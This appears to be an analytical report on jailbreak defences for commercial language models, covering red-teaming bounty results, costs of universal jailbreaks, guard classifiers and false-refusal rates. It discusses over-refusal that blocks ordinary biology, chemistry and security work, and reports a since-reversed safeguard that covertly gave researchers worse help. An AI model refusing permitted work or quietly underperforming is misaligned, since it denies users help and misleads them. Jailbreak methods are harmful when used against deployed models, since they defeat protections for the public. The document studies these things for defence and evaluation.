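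The strongest combination, which used Self-Reminder with two guards on the prompt and three on the answer, reduced attack success by 97.4%. Luo and Han then tried three of their combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a mostly different set of harmful requests. The reductions ranged from 84.8% to 100%, so the guards evidently work on more than the old models used to select them.

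Luo and Han left out defences that require retraining the protected model. Their first round of tests still gives some idea of how much training matters, because they ran the attacks on six models with no added defence. The most effective attack succeeded on 97% to 100% of harmful requests to five of the models, but only 60% of those to Claude Sonnet 4. Another attack succeeded on 81% to 95% of requests to the same five, and 12% of those to Claude. In pilot runs on the newest commercial models, attacks almost never worked. The low rates strongly suggest that better training helps, but an outsider can't be sure that training is the reason, because a company can run guards behind its service without telling anyone.

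The choice of attacks may favour the guards. Luo and Han selected attacks for their success against undefended models, not for their ability to get past a guard, and each attack consisted of a single message.

### What paid attackers found

Unlike a fixed set of attacks, people can change their approach when they are blocked. For its first large red-teaming programme, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who look for security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. It gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all of them.

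The estimate of 4,720 hours of work has a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000". The participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, though nine contained more than six such answers. When Anthropic required full detail, the best report contained answers to five questions, and the best participant obtained answers to six across all their reports.

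Anthropic uses that participant to explain why partial success matters less than it seems. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, and an attacker may already know some of them, so this is an illustration, not an estimate of the danger.

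These guards blocked 44% of ordinary traffic, so the finding of "no universal jailbreak" applies to a system too restrictive to sell. Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 tested guards meant to be more practical. Its 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. There were no successes in the first five days and four in the last two, including one universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered a second jailbreak borderline universal.

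The two results differ less than they seem to. If universal jailbreaks were equally hard to find in both tests, a single discovery would have a 44% chance of falling in the demonstration, which accounted for 3,700 of the 8,420 hours. The difference is more convincing when all four successes are counted, because the chance that all of them would fall in the demonstration is 0.44⁴, or about 4%. However, the demonstration had fewer questions, and an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out.

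#### Four generations of guards

In January 2026 Anthropic published results from red-teaming four successive systems. It counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if the attack got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail given by a model without safeguards. The intervals below assume that discoveries are independent, rare events.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
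|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

All four intervals overlap a great deal. If the exchange classifier were no better than the separate classifiers, it would still have two or fewer of the two systems' 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time, because it received fewer queries. The same calculation gives 11% for the cascade and 15% for the system with a probe. None of these comparisons is strong enough to show an improvement over the separate classifiers, and the data can't rank the three newer systems.

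Together, the newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 8.1 per million. If nothing had improved, a rate that low would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that guards work better when they read the prompt and answer together than when they read them separately. The evidence is weaker than the 4.5% figure suggests, because one skilled person can find several related vulnerabilities, so the discoveries aren't fully independent.

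The test conditions also differed between systems. The separate classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade protected Claude Opus 4, and the system with a probe protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic considers the difference between models minor, but it also replaced four of the eight questions, starting with the test of the cascade. In the 2025 programme, the easiest question was answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in four, so changing half the questions could alter the count by itself.

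From the cascade onwards, participants also received sample questions with the marking scheme, and the top reward rose to $35,000. Both changes should have helped attackers, which makes the low counts more impressive. But Anthropic reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting some attacks that still counted as serious. It also stopped charging queries against participants' credits. If people then sent more queries per idea, the rate per query would have fallen even if the guards had not changed.

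Universal jailbreaks are even rarer, so their counts are weaker evidence. Participants found four that got the system with separate classifiers to answer every question at half the detail, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimate. The exchange classifier had one, which took 100 hours. The system with a probe had none in an estimated 1,736 hours, but a system exactly as vulnerable as the separate classifiers would have had about a 32% chance of the same result. Nobody in the reward programme got the cascade to answer every question as fully as an unguarded model, but Anthropic notes that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

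Better evidence for the newest design comes from Anthropic's tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work it had never used for training. The probe alone let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, and a probe and a classifier worked better together than either did alone. Anthropic chose the weights for the combination on the same exchanges, which makes its result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did nearly as well.

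All of this evidence compares guards with other guards. Anthropic did not pay people to attack the same models without guards, or with a stronger built-in defence instead, so the campaigns can't show how much of the difficulty of jailbreaking them came from safety training.

### The cost of breaking a whole system

FAR.AI's leaderboard compares companies instead of defences. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe how the nonprofit ran the same attacks against four commercial models in July 2026 and estimated what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak:

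| Model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,000 |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 are statistical lower bounds. They depend on how many attacks the testers tried as well as on how good the defences are, so the true values could be far apart. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

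The cost estimates for Grok and Gemini are probably too high. When Timm and colleagues checked their automatic judges against people, the judges wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, just short of the 75% needed to count as universal. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which tend to work better against strong defences but cost more to run.

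The gap between Gemini and the two strongest systems is more than fiftyfold, which is too large for such errors to explain. But FAR.AI tested each system through its public interface, as a customer would use it, so its results don't separate the effect of guards from that of training. A request might fail because the model declined, because a classifier blocked the prompt, or because another classifier blocked the answer, and the tester may see much the same thing each time. To separate these effects, a company would have to switch off the layers one by one, as OpenAI did for SecureBio. FAR.AI sensibly recommends several layers of screening, but its cost figures are not evidence of how well the layers work. FAR.AI has also done red-teaming for Anthropic, whose model was one of the two strongest. It applied the same attacks to every company's system, which limits how much that connection could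 have affected the results.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a comparison that at least holds the model constant. Davies's team at Britain's AI Security Institute needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. General intelligence can't explain the difference. In a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

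Davies attributes the big improvements to deliberate investment in a few dangerous subjects, and mentions both separate classifiers and extra training of the model. Attackers who adapt to a published defence have so far beaten both kinds, and he expects their methods to become more complex as defences improve. A model that is very hard to break on biology may have had almost no work done on fraud. The thirtyfold gap within a single model therefore gives operators a reason to ask which subjects a defence was built for before asking whether it is a separate guard or built into the model.

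## What false refusals cost

Almost all requests to a chatbot are harmless, so even a very accurate guard can be wrong nearly every time it blocks one. Suppose a service receives a million requests, ten of them harmful, and the guard catches 95% of those, or 9.5 on average. With a false refusal rate of 0.05%, it also blocks about 500 harmless requests, so its precision (the share of blocks that are justified) is 9.5 ÷ 509.5, or 1.9%. With a rate of 0.38%, it blocks about 3,800 harmless requests and its precision falls to 0.25%.

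Catching more attacks would barely change this. If the guard caught all ten harmful requests at the 0.05% rate, precision would rise only to 2.0%. In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false refusal rate, then

precision = h × r ÷ (h × r + (1 − h) × f)

When h is tiny, false refusals make up nearly all of the denominator. For half of the blocks in this example to be justified, f would have to be about 0.001%, or one harmless request in 105,000. The lowest rate Anthropic has published for its guards on real traffic is 0.036%, nearly 40 times as high.

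A guard with low precision can still be useful. At the 0.05% rate, a blocked request has a 1 in 54 chance of being harmful, compared with 1 in 100,000 before the guard checks it. That justifies running a second, more expensive check, but it is weak grounds for closing somebody's account.

Mistakes matter less when a check doesn't interrupt the user. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after it replies and give it a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. In a million harmless conversations, that would be 10,000 false alarms. Few users would put up with that many refusals, but reviewers can start with the highest scores and stop when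 they run out of time.

### Published rates on real traffic

Anthropic has published more refusal rates than most developers, but they measure different things:

| Guard | Subject | Measured on | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude.ai traffic | about 44% |
| Improved classifiers, 2025 | The same | Claude.ai traffic | about 1.74% |
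| Improved classifiers, 2025 | Chemical weapons only | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more than without guards |
| Probe, then probe and classifier, 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A month of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% |

The fall in blocked ordinary traffic from 44% to 1.74% is the easiest result to interpret, because the guards covered the same subject matter before and after. The improved guards missed no more of the recorded attacks, after Anthropic had expanded the list of permitted subjects, trained on more data and reset the thresholds. The more often quoted figure of 0.38 points comes from guards that covered only chemical weapons, so they had fewer subjects on which to make mistakes.

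Anthropic calls the 2026 rate of 0.05% substantially lower than the earlier 0.38%, but the older figure is a share of conversations and the newer one is a share of queries. If a guard wrongly blocks 0.05% of queries, independently of each other, about 0.4% of conversations with eight queries will contain a wrongful block. The change of unit alone could account for the whole difference.

In a fairer comparison in the same paper, Anthropic measured the share of production traffic that four systems refused. The earlier pair of classifiers refused 0.073%, the exchange classifier 0.038%, the cascade of two classifiers 0.036% and the newest system 0.050%. The newest system therefore refused about a third less traffic than the earlier pair, but more than the two systems in between.

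These rates also depend on the thresholds Anthropic chose. For the earlier pair and the exchange classifier, it set them to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, whereas in 2025 it had allowed a much higher rate. A developer can publish almost any refusal rate by moving the threshold, so the rate means little without the share of attacks stopped at the same setting.

### Who gets the refusals

False refusals mostly affect people who work near the forbidden subject, which an average over all traffic doesn't show. Anthropic tested its chemical-weapons guards on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. Claude refused 3.6% of them, and the guards blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals on general traffic. If chemistry made up 1% of a service's requests, a 3.4% error rate there would add only 0.034 percentage points to the overall rate, so an operator could report a very low average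 while one in thirty chemistry requests failed.

The guards also make more errors on harder questions. The same guards blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Anthropic thinks the guards did not understand the harder chemistry well enough. When it compared equally robust guards of different sizes, the larger ones generally made fewer of these mistakes. A smaller guard may therefore save the operator compute but wrongly block more chemistry questions.

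### Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is the clearest case of a developer accepting many false refusals. Its classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the app notifies the user. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively to release the model safely and quickly, and that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to the older model for the time being.

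Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It means to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work, such as penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's systems with permission. It would mostly like to allow lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, but blocks "a large fraction" of it as a safety margin. It also means to allow plainly benign work, such as debugging, but the safety margin blocks some of that too.

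In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions included a fallback to the weaker model. This is a much higher rate of interference than 0.05% of queries, but not a hundred times higher, because a session contains many requests. With 20 requests per session and independent errors, a fallback in 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The errors were not independent, though. A programmer might never see a fallback, while a biologist would see one for nearly every biology question.

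Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users complained and that the blocking of ordinary biology questions became a running joke. Some users said that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task. When this happens, the user loses an answer and may also have to repair or repeat earlier work.

A safeguard that users could not see caused a separate controversy. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic had made Fable 5 give less effective help with developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Anthropic reversed this within days and apologised. It said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it and it has to be robust, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. That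 may be true, but a user who doesn't know about a false refusal can't report it, rephrase the request or go elsewhere. Willison welcomed the change and wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

#### What the evaluators could measure

Independent testers had trouble measuring how good Fable 5 was. In *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the newsletter The Batch reported that Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its index, while Vals AI found that it refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. In Anthropic's apps, a log recorded the switch but the answer did not mention it, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured. Developers who used the model through Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on.

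On exam questions like those in GPQA Diamond, a false refusal did the user little harm when another model answered instead. Fable 5 scored 93.2% on these science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the ones it refused, and 55.6% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered at least 37.6% of the questions in Fable 5's place.

Performance suffered more on harder work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, but the success rate was 17.6% when the safeguards diverted some or all of the work to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the fallback might not explain the whole gap. Falling back to an older model is of little use to someone who pays for the best model because the older one can't do the job.

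Fable 5 scored 75.1% overall on Vals AI's index with the fallback and 74.9% with refusals counted as failures. As with the refusal rates, the average can barely change even when the model has become almost unusable for one subject.

### Repairing the guard

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 because of the safeguard bypass that Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using the model, but it could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The suspension blocked all harmless requests for 19 days, until the model came back on 1 July with a retrained classifier.

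Anthropic found that the bypass, which the government treated as serious, had exposed only routine defensive work that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, could also do. In its view, the technique had unlocked only tasks within the safety margin. This supports having a margin, because an attacker who gets only that far gains little. But a wide margin also makes minor bypasses more likely, because getting the model to do any harmless task that the guard blocks can count as a "jailbreak".

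The new classifier stopped the reported technique over 99% of the time, but it also raised more false alarms in everyday coding and debugging, which Anthropic does not mean to block. A classifier developer in a hurry can stop a new attack by also blocking requests that resemble it, but finding out which of those requests are harmless takes longer.

Anthropic's repaired biology classifier, which cut fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%, reached users only in August, about two months after the launch. Anthropic spent several weeks on the repair, describing the permitted uses in detail and asking experts inside and outside the company for comments before it retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for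 professional biology research and drug development.

The 85% fall in fallbacks started from a very high level, because Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for security, saying only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Without the share of attacks caught before and after the change, outsiders can't check whether it weakened security.

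Retraining a guard takes little compute, so most of the work on these updates was presumably done by people. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also began to keep all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives. Because of that policy, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to submit its private questions to those models.

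Fable 5.1 followed in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its cybersecurity safeguards caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch and let every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, but they were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Because the new model was better at hacking, Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin while it worked on the classifiers. A developer may therefore have to widen the margin with each more capable model and then spend months narrowing it.

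### Over-refusal in built-in defences

Training a model to refuse can cause as many false refusals as using a guard model. The table compares some of the 2025 and 2026 results for built-in defences with those for two guards, using the prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench that sound alarming but are harmless.

| Defence | Test | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | XSTest | 15% |
| STAR-1, 7B model | XSTest | 30%, up from 0–3% |
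| AltTrain, 1,000 examples, 8B model | XSTest | 14%, up from 0.4% |
| AltTrain, 3,000 examples, 8B model | XSTest | 2.4%, up from 0.4% |
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | OR-Bench | A rise of at most 5 points |
| ASGuard, Llama 3.1 | OR-Bench | 66.8%, up from 28.9% |
| ASGuard, Qwen2.5 | OR-Bench | 70.5%, up from 12.9% |

Llama Guard's 15% follows from the precision and recall that Xie and colleagues measured. The guard caught 165 of the 200 unsafe prompts with a precision of 0.813, so it must have flagged about 203 prompts in all, including 38 of the 250 safe ones. This was the first Llama Guard, from 2023, and a newer guard might do better or worse. The test had too few safe prompts to tell whether Llama Guard's rate really differs from AltTrain's 14%.

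The guards look far better than ASGuard in the OR-Bench comparison, but the comparison favours them. Anthropic set the 5 points as a limit when it chose the thresholds, and the classifiers covered only chemical weapons, while OR-Bench's prompts cover many subjects. ASGuard retrains the model's refusals in general, so it has many more chances to make the model refuse harmless prompts.

AltTrain's 2.4% is one sign that a built-in defence can refuse few harmless prompts, and Mythos 5.1 is another. Anthropic reports that this model, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but more permissive safeguards, rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics. The false refusals on Fable 5.1 must therefore come mainly from its classifiers. However, Mythos 5.1 also gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, possibly because it refuses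 less readily.

A guard model that refuses too much is easier to correct than a retrained model that does the same. An operator can raise the guard's threshold in minutes or set different thresholds for different customers, but a retrained model has no threshold to adjust.

### Whether the margin is worth it

Anthropic defends the wide margin by arguing that the alternative was a later release, not a more precise guard. Waiting until the biology classifier was ready would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. Anthropic also argues that a false refusal is frustrating, while misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

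Nobody has measured the numbers that the second argument depends on, but an invented example shows what the argument requires. Suppose a wider margin raises the false refusal rate from 0.05% to 0.38% and the share of harmful requests caught from 95% to 98%. If ten in a million requests are harmful, the wider margin blocks about 3,300 more harmless requests per million and stops 0.3 more harmful ones, which is 11,000 false refusals for each extra harmful request stopped. If a false refusal wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time, the wider margin is worthwhile only if stopping one harmful request is worth more than $11,000. If a fallback reduces the user's loss to ten cents, that figure drops to $1,100.

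The expected harm from a request for help with a biological weapon easily exceeds $11,000, even if only a tiny fraction of such requests would ever lead to an attack. It is far below $11,000 for a request to find a software flaw that several other models could also find. The margin is therefore easier to defend in biology than in routine security work, where the June retraining added false refusals.

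Users can also object that this sum combines harms to different people. Doctors, biologists and people who defend computer networks get most of the false refusals, and they are among those who could do the most good with a better model. They may also give up sooner than a determined attacker, who expects to be blocked and tries again. Anthropic concedes much of this, and has said repeatedly that the safeguards are stricter than it would like and that it wants to narrow them.

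Anthropic's main way of reducing false refusals for professionals is to verify who they are. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a public model that keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in both fields can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes that Anthropic had recently expanded. A text classifier often can't tell a vaccine researcher from someone imitating one, so information about the user can prevent false refusals that retraining can't. Verification helps only those who apply and pass, which may be difficult for a student or an independent researcher.
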